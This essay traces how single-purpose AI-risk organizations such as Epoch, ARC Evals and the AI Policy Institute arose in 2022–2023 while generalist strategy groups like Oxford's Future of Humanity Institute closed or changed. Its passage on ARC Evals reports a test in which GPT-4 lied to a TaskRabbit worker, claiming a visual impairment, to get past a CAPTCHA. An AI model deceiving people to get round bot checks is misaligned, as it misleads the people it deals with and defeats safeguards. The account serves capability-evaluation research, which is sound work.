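# The turn from generalist AI strategy groups to single-service organizations, 2022–2023

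## The two kinds of organization and what changed

Through the 2010s, much of the research on whether advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe came from a few small generalist groups. They studied the whole transition to advanced AI, including when it might come, who would control it, how it could go badly wrong, and what governments, companies and donors should do beforehand. In 2022 and 2023, new organizations entered the field that each provided a single service. Epoch published data on trends in AI, ARC Evals (later renamed METR) tested what AI models can do, and the AI Policy Institute commissioned opinion polls. In the same years, several of the generalist groups closed, narrowed their work or received less attention.

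### Generalist strategy groups

A generalist strategy group is a research group that asks, across disciplines, how the whole transition to advanced AI may go and what people should do about it. Such a group would ask, for example, how long it would take AI systems to go from doing a fifth of the thinking work that people do to doing all of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a 2023 report around this question, as Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* recounts. The answer matters a good deal for planning. If the change takes fifteen years, legislatures can watch the early effects and respond, but if it takes one year, any rule that is going to help has to be in place before AI can do that first fifth. Answering the question requires work across several fields, because the answer depends on the economics of automation, the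 supply of computer chips and how far AI speeds up AI research itself.

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* divides this kind of work into research that clarifies the problem, such as a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive; research that identifies the available options, such as a list of what export controls on chips could achieve; and research that sets priorities among those options. Maas, in *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, also includes comparing entire theories of how things could turn out well to see where they conflict. Generalist groups wanted to do all of this and then combine the results.

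Four such groups matter most for the period.

- Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, and its philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists worked on macrostrategy, which means research on which large-scale developments and choices most affect humanity's long-run prospects.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, began inside FHI in 2018 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and studies the policies and institutions that could steer AI development.
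- The think tank Rethink Priorities ran an AI governance and strategy team, which by the account of Aird, Acharya, Guest and colleagues (2023), in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team*, had 11 staff in June 2023 and worked to reduce catastrophic risks from AI through research and by strengthening the field.
- Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder in these years (it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025), kept a worldview investigations team of its own, whose members studied the questions that its grantmaking depended on; Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith* lists one member's topics as AI scheming, existential risk from power-seeking AI and the computational capacity of the brain.

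FHI was by far the broadest of them. Its own list of key papers includes a model of an AI arms race, a proposal for sharing AI companies' windfall profits, an estimate of how well governments' measures against COVID-19 worked, and several attempts to explain why nobody has found extraterrestrial life. A list this varied is hard to summarize for someone who wants to know what the institute was for. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough ranks it among the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes anywhere.

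### What the strategists were trying to find out

People in this field use "intermediate goal" for a nearer aim that someone pursues because it should improve the final outcome. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people in October and November 2022, describes such a goal as more concrete than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less concrete than any particular intervention. It gives the example of cheaper malaria vaccines, which would be an intermediate goal in global health on the way to fewer deaths. For AI, Anderljung's *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* gives the example of getting outside experts to scrutinize the most powerful models without spreading those models' capabilities. Choosing an intermediate goal is harder than it looks. The access that lets an outsider inspect a model can also help someone copy it, so a carelessly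 chosen version of this goal might do net harm.

Strategic clarity means knowing which goals are worth pursuing now to make good outcomes from advanced AI more likely. For example, a law requiring companies to get a licence before training a very large model might make catastrophe less likely, or it might mostly hand the market to a few incumbents and push development into countries with looser rules. Someone without strategic clarity can describe both possibilities but has no good way to choose between them.

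Maas distinguishes strategic clarity from agreement. Strategic consensus would mean that nearly everyone in the field shares the same plan, while strategic coherence requires only that different groups' plans do not wreck one another. A field could do reasonably well with several clear plans and no consensus, provided it had coherence. But in Maas's view, it needs at least one clear account to act on, which must include a detailed picture of the problem, knowledge of the available options, and a theory of how some combination of those options would lead to success.

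### Single-service organizations

A single-service organization supplies one kind of output, such as trend data, model tests or polls, often for free. When Epoch AI announced itself, its founders had already collected figures on the training compute of more than 100 machine learning models (training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) and put the dataset online with an interactive chart. Donations fund METR, and AI companies contribute access to their models and tokens, the units in which they meter use. Organizations can also sell their services, and Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* now offers custom work.

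Of the three new organizations, Epoch studies trends in machine learning and forecasts when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. ARC Evals, which began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for technical research on AI safety, tests whether cutting-edge AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson co-founded, commissions surveys of American voters on AI and brings the results to politicians and the press.

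ARC Evals' product was the capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Its early homepage described tests for "autonomous replication", the ability of an AI system to keep itself running on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The staff gave a model tools for running code and controlling a browser, then set it a task that such a system would need to manage, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server. When the model output an action that was safe and legal, the staff carried it out and returned the result to the model. If the action could cause real harm, they simulated the result. For instance, when a model tried to send an email, a researcher intercepted it and wrote the reply. The staff then looked for the places where the model got stuck,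 made small changes to the prompt and tried again.

The most capable public models of the time did not seem able to manage fairly basic steps, though ARC Evals cautioned that its staff had not yet trained the models further to repair their weaknesses, and that a determined developer might have got better results from them. One test of OpenAI's GPT-4 still became widely known. According to TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2024), the model hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to screen out bots. When the worker asked whether the client was a robot, the model claimed to have a visual impairment. The researchers had given it a hint, so the episode is better evidence that the model could deceive someone than that it could accomplish much on its own.

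That anecdote is easy to retell, which is part of what "legibility" refers to. Legibility is how easily an outsider with little context can see what a project does and judge whether it works. A stranger can open Epoch's dataset, pick a model and compare the figure with its developers' paper. The same stranger could spend a week on a long report about how quickly AI might go from partial to full automation and still not know whether to believe it. Maas uses the word more narrowly, for how well researchers within the field can see what their colleagues are working on and why, and he thinks the field was doing poorly by that standard too. A project's legibility doesn't determine whether its question is important or its answer is right.

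The line between the two kinds of organization is blurry in places. Epoch's founders wanted their data to support AI strategy, and one of them, Lennart Heim, also worked on GovAI's policy team. AIPI fits least well of the three. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it promised policy proposals and open advocacy for a cautious approach, with polling as its means of influence. It belongs with the specialists because polls were the first thing it offered the public, and the part of its work that The Hill covered in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

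### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2021 | GovAI becomes an independent nonprofit |
| April 2022 | Epoch starts work |
| June 2022 | Epoch announces itself in public |
| 2022 | Beth Barnes leaves OpenAI and starts what becomes ARC Evals, by TIME's account |
| 11 November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a large donor to the field, files for bankruptcy |
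| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| Summer 2023 | AIPI launches with a poll of 1,001 voters, which YouGov conducted from 18 to 21 July |
| 19 September 2023 | ARC Evals announces that it will separate from ARC |
| 4 December 2023 | ARC Evals becomes a standalone nonprofit under the name METR |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty of Philosophy decides not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff |
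| 16 April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |

Epoch dates its founding to April 2022. The entry *Epoch AI* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists the group's announcement under 23 June on Epoch's website and 27 June on the forum.

Two of the three specialists predate ChatGPT. Epoch was founded seven months before its release, and ARC Evals began in 2022, so it also came first unless it started in the last month of that year. Public and political demand for facts after ChatGPT made AI famous may explain the founding of AIPI, which launched about eight months after ChatGPT. For the other two, it could at most explain how they grew and why people paid attention to them. FTX's bankruptcy also came after Epoch's founding, and probably after ARC Evals' as well. The freeze at FHI came about two years before any of the three existed.

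### Five explanations

The rise of single-service organizations and the troubles of generalist groups may be separate events. Displacement, in the strict sense, means that one organization lost money, staff or audience because another gained them. Overlap in time doesn't establish that, and a cause that helped the specialists need not have hurt the generalists. People who try to explain the shift usually cite one of four causes.

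- Funders came to prefer work whose quality they could judge without being experts, and a dataset or a test result is easier to judge than a theory of how the century will go.
- Policymakers who had begun to take AI seriously wanted numbers they could cite.
- Organizations that only measured things looked neutral, and so gained credibility with companies and officials who would have distrusted a group with a plan for the world.
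- Strategy research had run its course, because years of effort by capable people had not settled which intermediate goals were worth pursuing.

A fifth, more mundane explanation is that there were now things to measure. A group that wanted to chart training compute needed a long enough run of models, and by early 2022 Epoch's founders had more than 100. A group that wanted to test for autonomous replication needed models that could at least attempt the component tasks, and developers willing to let outsiders test them. By 2023 ARC Evals had both, with Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. A pollster can ask voters about AI in any year, but the answers mean more once the voters have used it. If this explanation is right, the specialists could have appeared without anyone first losing patience with strategy. It also fits the dates, since the models that Epoch counted existed before ChatGPT. It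 does much less to explain why a philosophy faculty would stop an institute from hiring in 2020.

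## What became of the generalist groups

The Future of Humanity Institute closed, and Rethink Priorities' team became a narrower policy institute. GovAI grew, and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team continued until its members left in 2025.

The evidence needed to show that specialists displaced a generalist group depends on what happened to the group. If it closed, the evidence would be a donor moving money from it to a specialist, or so many researchers leaving for specialists that the group could not continue. If it narrowed its work, the evidence would be that it dropped a subject because Epoch or ARC Evals already covered it, or that a donor told it to become more like them. A group absorbed by a larger body was displaced only if the parent decided it could get the same answers from a specialist. Displacement is hardest to show for a group that grew, though it may still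 have lost a particular grant or a good researcher to a specialist.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI had money that it could not spend. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It was about three times what the Oxford Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors had together given FHI up to 2016. Much of the money stayed unspent because the faculty had few administrators to process new hires and later stopped FHI from hiring. It is hard to see how a rival for grants could have left FHI short of money.

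The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had grown from a director and three salaried researchers to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020, the faculty froze both hiring and fundraising. (Ough puts the hiring freeze late in the year and notes that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions.) FHI was unusually exposed because it hired people on contracts of two or three years and, by the estimate in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. At that rate, with no new hires, a staff of 40 falls to 12 after one round of contracts. The real decline was probably gentler, since a director who can't hire has a reason to keep the people he has. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs at FHI, left in June 2022, the same month Epoch announced itself. By then, headcount had still fallen back to where it was when she arrived in 2017.

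The faculty's reasons are less clear, because nearly all the accounts come from FHI's side. Sandberg, one of the first researchers FHI hired, warns that his history is not unbiased, and he describes a slow suffocation by bureaucracy. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The institute had also outgrown its host faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

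People who worked at FHI also acknowledge the institute's own mistakes. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg writes that it invested too little in university politics, several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in the university would take a message, and kept its informal early structure for too long. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back administratively by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Open Philanthropy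 was trying to help this generalist group survive, but staff told Ough that the approach was badly received.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist, and he went back to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and denied that the email had influenced the decision. Oxford gave no specific reason in its public statement. It said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that such a review led to the closure, and it acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment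 to Ough.

The evidence on motive is therefore one-sided, since Sandberg worked at FHI and Ough's magazine, *Asterisk*, receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder. It remains unclear how to divide the blame between the faculty and the institute, but the case against the specialists is much weaker than the case against either. None of the specialist organizations existed when the freeze began, and the university's statement that it could not manage the institute does not imply that anyone else did the institute's work better. Breadth alone was not enough to close a group in that faculty either. The Global Priorities Institute, another big-picture group there, outlived FHI, and Ough describes it as less zany and more legible to academics.

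Of the senior researchers whose next jobs Ough reports, Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety start-up, Toby Ord went to the Oxford Martin School and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. These few cases don't show where everyone went, and some of the junior researchers who left after 2020 may well have gone to specialists. But people had always come and gone at FHI, and departures after 2020 did so much harm because the institute could rarely hire replacements.

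### GovAI grows outside the university

FHI's staff discussed leaving Oxford, or moving to one of its colleges or to the physics faculty, but they valued the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. GovAI, which had become FHI's largest team by 2021, did leave, and Sandberg writes that it went to escape the restrictions the philosophy faculty had imposed. Its departure therefore accounts for part of FHI's decline, but GovAI was itself a generalist group.

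When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, it named ten core team members, with Ben Garfinkel as acting director. Its funders were Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Emerging Risk Research and Effective Altruism Funds. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its temporary fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status and administrative support. By May 2024 the team had reached 25 people, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). The two counts may not match exactly, because GovAI's core researchers include some academics it doesn't employ. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023 and took 24 people into its three-month fellowships, twice as many as the year before. Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, was about to commit enough to cover most of GovAI's expenses for another two years.

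GovAI also set up a policy team, because it saw too little rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. Anderljung started the team with his colleagues Jonas Schuett and Lennart Heim. It began with three subjects: whether governments could use computing hardware to monitor powerful AI systems or restrict access to them, how AI companies should govern themselves, and what present-day regulation would help most with later, more advanced systems. The planned work was still strategy research, but it was meant to end in recommendations. Some projects would start from a distant outcome, such as effective international treaties on AI, and work backwards to what to recommend now. Others would start from a possible event, such as a US government investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, and ask how to prepare for it.

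GovAI counted more than 60 outputs between January 2023 and March 2024. They include a study of scenarios for the transition to artificial general intelligence and the paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Many more deal with matters a government could act on within a year or two, such as checks on the customers of cloud-computing companies. GovAI also lent staff to the British government and advised it around the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. This activity suggests that GovAI was not losing its audience to Epoch or ARC Evals.

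GovAI's annual report lists three departures among its core staff. Heim went to lead a team at RAND, an American policy research organization, while Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke left for Anthropic. None of the three moved to a single-service organization, although Heim had already co-founded one. The two kinds of organization had little need to compete. For example, GovAI's list of outputs includes a report on trends in machine learning hardware that Heim wrote with Marius Hobbhahn and Gökçe Aydos and that Epoch published on its website.

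### Rethink Priorities' team becomes a policy institute

Rethink Priorities' AI governance and strategy team made a sharper turn than GovAI. In June 2023 it said it should do more work directly relevant to decisions than it had in 2022, and less work to improve strategic clarity, at least for the coming months. Governments and the public had become concerned about AI faster than the team had expected, and major domestic legislation now looked achievable. Events were also moving quickly, so long strategic projects went out of date sooner.

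The team reorganized around this judgement and settled on four subjects: computing hardware, China, the internal practices of AI companies, and US regulation. Most of this work had begun only that spring. Managers split large projects into smaller ones and tried to give each person one major task at a time. The group working on AI companies expected to publish new recommendations every two to four weeks from mid-August. Some strategic work continued, with one researcher still studying how likely governments were to take part in developing advanced AI.

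None of the team's reasons concerned a competitor. It reported more demand from decision-makers than its 11 people could meet, and it was ready to hire if someone funded it. It also described most of its changes as small or moderate and thought it might return to strategic questions once it had more expertise or fewer chances to influence policy. Its worry about work going out of date would apply even if no specialist had ever existed, because AI could change enough during a year spent on a governance plan to undermine the plan's assumptions.

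The team then became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Its launch text, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, covers work planned for 2024 and describes three teams, on AI regulation, computing hardware, and international governance and China. There was no longer a separate team for the internal practices of AI companies. IAPS promised both deep research on its own agenda and quick briefings for decision-makers, so it had narrowed its subjects without becoming a single-service organization. It also kept working in Epoch's area. Researchers who study export controls on AI chips need figures on computing power, and free figures make their work easier. The June account gives a headcount but no budget, and the launch text gives neither, so the two documents don't show whether a donor had pushed for the change.

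### Open Philanthropy's researchers leave

Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team had an unusual purpose for a research group inside a funder. According to Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, it investigated the main beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes and wrote down the reasoning. Carlsmith joined at the beginning of 2019, as the team was starting, and later led it. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Ajeya Cotra studied how soon transformative AI might arrive, Tom Davidson how fast it would develop from there and whether it could cause explosive economic growth, and Carlsmith whether AI systems might seek power. The team wanted thoughtful outsiders to be able to follow the argument without trusting Open Philanthropy's staff, and either accept it or show where it went wrong, though it knew that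 most of the audience would never try.

Cotra, the first person known to have left the team in this period, moved from research to grantmaking within Open Philanthropy in late 2022, according to its *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session with staff. The earlier grantmakers for technical safety work had left, and suitable replacements were hard to find. A year later Open Philanthropy (2023) wrote that its staff had been rationing important research for lack of time, including detailed studies of competing technical approaches to AI safety. But it was also adding research capacity. Its cause prioritization team, which compared priorities across catastrophic risks, was a couple of months old in October 2023 and hiring.

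The closest case to a specialist organization drawing someone away from a generalist group is that of Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, whose essays had summarized much of the worldview team's research. He stepped down as chief executive in 2023 to work full-time on AI safety. By October, some of his projects concerned responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies tie their safety precautions to their models' tested capabilities. This subject is close to ARC Evals' work, which suggests that a prominent strategist's interests had shifted toward capability evaluations, but not that a specialist organization had recruited him from a generalist group.

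Both research teams ended in 2025, for different reasons. The cause prioritization team's last leader gave these reasons in February 2026, in reply to Ozzie Gooen, who had raised the matter on the EA Forum. Management closed the cause prioritization team because it did not seem on track to answer management's most important strategic questions, and because the grantmaking teams knew their own fields better. Gooen understood that most of its members moved elsewhere in the organization, which makes this the closest case to absorption. The worldview investigations team wound down in the second half of the year because its members took other jobs; management did not decide to close it. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model Claude. These departures left the organization with little dedicated research capacity on catastrophic risks, but they came at least two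 years after the specialist organizations appeared.

### When specialists and generalists compete

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman studied organizations much as ecologists study species. Their paper *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) sets out a theory of when generalists do better than specialists. An organization's niche is the range of conditions in which it can survive. A generalist has a wide niche, but it has to keep people and skills that it may not need at the moment. A specialist relies on one set of conditions and does very well while they last.

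A small invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose that demand switches between two conditions. A specialist earns 10 in the condition that suits it and 2 in the other, while a generalist earns 7 in both. If the specialist's condition holds for a share *p* of the time, it earns 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 7 only if *p* is above 0.625. When the future is less predictable than that, the generalist does better, unless the opposite condition is common enough to favour the opposite specialist. Much depends on how well one organization can do both kinds of work. If a generalist earned only 5 in each condition, one of the two specialists would beat it at every value of *p*. (Using averages like this assumes that a specialist can live through its bad spells.)

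FHI's history supports the case for breadth under uncertainty. It began with the ethics of human enhancement, moved on to AI when that looked more important, and already had a biosecurity team when COVID-19 arrived. After ChatGPT, policymakers' demand concentrated on regulation and facts about current models, which corresponds to a higher *p* in the example. Rethink Priorities then narrowed roughly as one would expect. Hannan and Freeman, however, thought that most organizations change too slowly to adapt, so new kinds replace old ones mainly through foundings and failures. Rethink Priorities' team reorganized within months. FHI did fail, but because of its relations with its host university, which a model of demand does not cover.

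Glenn Carroll added a complication in *Concentration and Specialization* (1985), a study of American newspapers. Large general papers compete for the mass of ordinary readers, and a few of them win. The winners aim at the middle of the market, which leaves readers with particular interests unserved, and small specialist papers can live on those readers. Sociologists call this resource partitioning. It produces more specialists and fewer generalists, so it is easily mistaken for displacement, even though the general papers that closed lost to other general papers.

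I would not take the comparison with newspapers very far, since AI strategy had no mass market and GovAI did not drive FHI out of business. But in both fields, organizations compete only to the extent that they depend on the same resources. Epoch's dataset and ARC Evals' tests had no close equivalent among the generalist groups' main products. Polling overlapped more, because GovAI also surveyed the public in the United States and Europe, but GovAI still grew.

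Displacement by specialists is most plausible in funding, because the organizations relied on a small set of donors who had less to give. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022 and later regained half of that loss. The collapse of FTX removed another large funder of work on catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy paused new commitments in this area until early 2023. With funding this limited, a grant to a specialist could leave a generalist without money even if their work did not overlap. Yet GovAI expanded throughout this period, and by autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy aimed to give more than $100 million a year to AI governance and policy alone. GovAI's total spending for 2023 was less than 4% of that target.

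Staff were also scarce, but the recurring competitor for them was an AI company, Anthropic, which hired le Roux and Bluemke from GovAI and Carlsmith from Open Philanthropy. The generalist groups might still have grown faster without the specialists, or someone who joined Epoch in 2022 might have applied to FHI if FHI had been able to hire. Departure lists cannot rule that out, because they omit people who never joined.

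The larger groups' histories also don't settle the matter for smaller ones, such as AI Impacts, Convergence Analysis and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A group of a few people can lose its main donor or best researcher with little public trace, so judging these three would require their staff numbers and budgets for each year. AI Impacts would be the first to check. According to Ough, it grew out of work by Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others. It collects experts' views on AI to inform decision-makers, which puts it closer to Epoch's readers, and perhaps to Epoch's donors, than FHI ever was.

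| Group | Outcome | Stated cause | Did a specialist take its money, staff or audience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Shrank after the 2020 freeze and closed on 16 April 2024 | Oxford told Bostrom it lacked the capacity to manage the institute; FHI's staff blame faculty bureaucracy and, in part, themselves | Money: no, much of its largest grant went unspent. Staff: no sign among senior researchers; incomplete for junior ones. Audience: no sign |
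| GovAI | Left Oxford in 2021 and grew to 25 people by May 2024 | Escape from faculty restrictions, then rising demand from governments | No sign of a loss; the core staff who left went to RAND and Anthropic |
| Rethink Priorities' AI governance and strategy team | Narrowed its work in 2023 and became IAPS | New chances to influence policy; strategic research dated quickly | Audience: no, demand exceeded its capacity. Money and staff: no loss reported, but no budget figures |
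| Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team | Wound down in the second half of 2025 | Members left for other jobs | No sign; Carlsmith went to Anthropic |
| Open Philanthropy's cause prioritization team | Closed in 2025; most members reportedly moved to other teams there | Management doubted it would answer their main strategic questions | No sign |

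## Strategy research that did not settle what to do

The generalist groups seem to have lost little to the specialists, but strategy research could have lost support even without a rival to replace it. People who call it exhausted may mean that researchers have answered the main questions, that nobody could answer them in time to be useful, or that the answers convinced only people who already agreed. What donors should do depends on which of these is true. If the main questions have been answered, donors should pay people to act on the answers. If they can't be answered in time, everyone has to learn to act without answers. If sound answers are failing to persuade people, the field needs better evidence or more open argument, which may take more research.

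### A funder's three bottlenecks

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, wrote in a July 2021 EA Forum post that the organization had struggled since about 2015, when it began making such grants, to find enough that would do sufficient good per dollar. He was giving his own views rather than his employer's, and he attributed the difficulty to three bottlenecks.

One was a shortage of people. Muehlhauser was looking for longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future, and he guessed that there were only a few thousand. (He started from an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% of effective altruists put the long-term future first.) Far fewer had the skills for AI governance or any interest in it. Most of the grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists and might never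 have heard of longtermism.

Muehlhauser's second bottleneck was a lack of strategic clarity. He did not know which intermediate goals to fund, and for some goals he could not tell whether success would do more good than harm. If he had known what to pay people for, their own priorities would not have mattered much. A donor who wants fewer deaths from malaria, for example, can fund a vaccine laboratory whose staff care mostly about immunology.

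He could try to get the missing clarity by funding research, but there were too few longtermists to do it, and he found it hard to define projects that other researchers could do in their place. A minority of such projects involved information that might be dangerous to spread. More often, the difficulty was that people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they care about. For instance, an economist who studies automation might reasonably leave out the case in which AI takes over nearly all work, while a longtermist might care almost exclusively about that case.

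Muehlhauser had also spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and he reported "very little consensus" on which ones were worth pursuing. They also disagreed on the more basic questions of whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk of catastrophe (which came up again in 2026), whether developers could reliably align a superhuman system built with roughly current methods, and how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe. Agreement might have fallen over the previous few years, though Muehlhauser noted that the group had grown and brought in more opinions.

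Strategists had not settled what to do, and it is harder to say from this evidence whether they ever could. Muehlhauser doubted that anyone can forecast so far ahead, but he thought the next few years might bring a breakthrough on one or more of the bottlenecks. Open Philanthropy could spend heavily on a goal once its own staff were clear enough about it, even if others disagreed. It already funded a few goals that he considered clearly worthwhile, such as some lines of technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what their designers want). He took the veterans' disagreement mainly as a sign that the underlying questions were hard to resolve with the evidence they had.

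### The research he found most useful

Muehlhauser warned anyone tempted to work on strategic clarity that several people, himself included, had tried, and that it was unclear whether the field knew much more as a result. The work had to be probably correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on, and doing all three at once was very hard. He recommended that people who still wanted to try first study many subjects, talk at length with veterans and work in a relevant part of a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Otherwise, they could take a narrow question from someone closer to having that background, even if they did not fully understand why the answer mattered.

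He also listed the research since 2015 that he had found most informative. Much of it came from OpenAI and Open Philanthropy and concerned the speed of AI progress: measurements of training compute, studies of how models improve as they get larger, and forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He included work on the computer chip supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The last item on his list was *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's speculative book about an economy run by copies of human minds on computers.

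That list makes only a weak case for replacing strategists with specialists. Someone reading it in 2021 could have concluded that the field needed an organization to collect data on trends in AI, and Epoch started work the following April. But several of the reports on timelines came from Open Philanthropy's own generalist researchers, and *The Age of Em* is a book that is nothing like a dataset. The list also includes no tests for dangerous capabilities, which ARC Evals produced, and no opinion polls, which the AI Policy Institute produced. Muehlhauser thought that the work on the list had added only small amounts of clarity. Whether a goal is worth pursuing depends on many factors, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth.

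His advice to take narrow questions has a similar limit, because somebody has to choose them. A researcher can count training compute without a theory of how the AI transition will go, but a policymaker who hears that compute has grown tenfold still needs someone to explain which plans should change as a result. If nobody does the broader work, specialists will tend to answer whatever questions suit their data.

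### An objection, and private work that failed to convince

One of the first commenters on the post was surprised to hear that strategic work was so hard, because they thought hardly anyone had tried it. They had helped governments with long-term decisions and knew the usual methods, such as testing a plan against several possible futures, listing the assumptions that would make it fail if they proved false, and having officials role-play a crisis. They had seen very little of this in longtermist research on AI, or even a plain list of goals that someone might pursue. People at GovAI, CSET and other groups had repeatedly told the commenter that nobody was doing the policy research they had in mind, or that it was another organization's job.

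The commenter also thought good goals were fairly easy to find. Their example was making sure that people with influence over AI are well equipped to make decisions in a crisis. One policy that follows from this goal is to set clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems.

Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was under way at any given time. But people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years, and it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Even goals like the commenter's did not have general support. In some cases the critics doubted that achieving such goals would make much difference, rather than expecting them to do harm.

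His reply is the most direct evidence for the view that strategy researchers had answers but could not persuade their readers. But it concerns documents that outsiders cannot read, so they cannot tell whether the arguments were weak or the readers stubborn. Keeping the work private may have been part of the problem, because critics could not find its mistakes and later researchers could not build on the parts that were right.

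Researchers had reasons for the secrecy. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 podcast interview, Aird gave examples of how well-meant action on AI can backfire. A hasty policy may stay in place for years, campaigners may turn AI risk into a partisan cause, and warnings about how powerful AI could become may persuade ambitious people to build it first. Aird, who co-led Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, considered research safer than action partly because researchers can decide afterwards whether to publish, and for whom. This precaution is sensible for any one project, but if many researchers take it, the field will have trouble showing outsiders what it has learned.

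Later evidence mostly supports the commenter's complaint about neglect. Aird told Hear This Idea that his team was compiling a single database of policy ideas that the US government might adopt within five to ten years. He found it odd that nobody had done this before, and attributed the gap to the field's small size. A later post, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, was still recommending scenario methods to AI strategists, and reported much less work on how things could go well than on how they could go wrong. This line of research was probably not exhausted, since its practitioners had barely used some of the standard methods.

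### Asking the field what it wanted

The Rethink Priorities survey on intermediate goals supplied the list that the commenter had missed. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, and 107 of the 229 people invited (47%) replied. Aird's interviewer estimated that the field had around 200 people, so the invitations may have reached most of it.

Respondents described their "theory of victory", the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good results. They then said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest others. Rethink Priorities also asked them how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was and when they expected transformative AI.

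Judging goals one at a time is easier than choosing between them, and a survey respondent could have welcomed funding for dozens of goals without saying which ones to drop. If most of the experts had formed their views from the same few reports, their agreement would also add little evidence beyond those reports. To show that a goal is worth pursuing, someone still has to work backwards from a good outcome and explain how the goal contributes to it.

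The survey's announcement gives no results for individual goals. At first, readers had to request access to the folder holding the summary, though Rethink Priorities approved every request, usually within a day. By July 2023 anyone with the link could open the folder, but Rethink Priorities still expected readers to follow its policy on sharing the contents. The survey could therefore inform donors and researchers, but it could do little to settle the public argument over how far the field agreed.

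The one result Aird gave in his interview was that respondents put a 50% chance on transformative AI arriving by roughly 2042, compared with about 2060 in a large survey of mainstream machine learning researchers. This central estimate does not show how far respondents agreed, since it could come from a group that mostly agrees or from one split between 2030 and 2060. Aird's own estimate was around 2040, but he would not have been shocked if it took five years or 120. When the interviewer asked whether the field had a plan, he said it didn't. People in the field did not fully agree even on the broadest aims, such as whether to plan for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully about what to do with its future.

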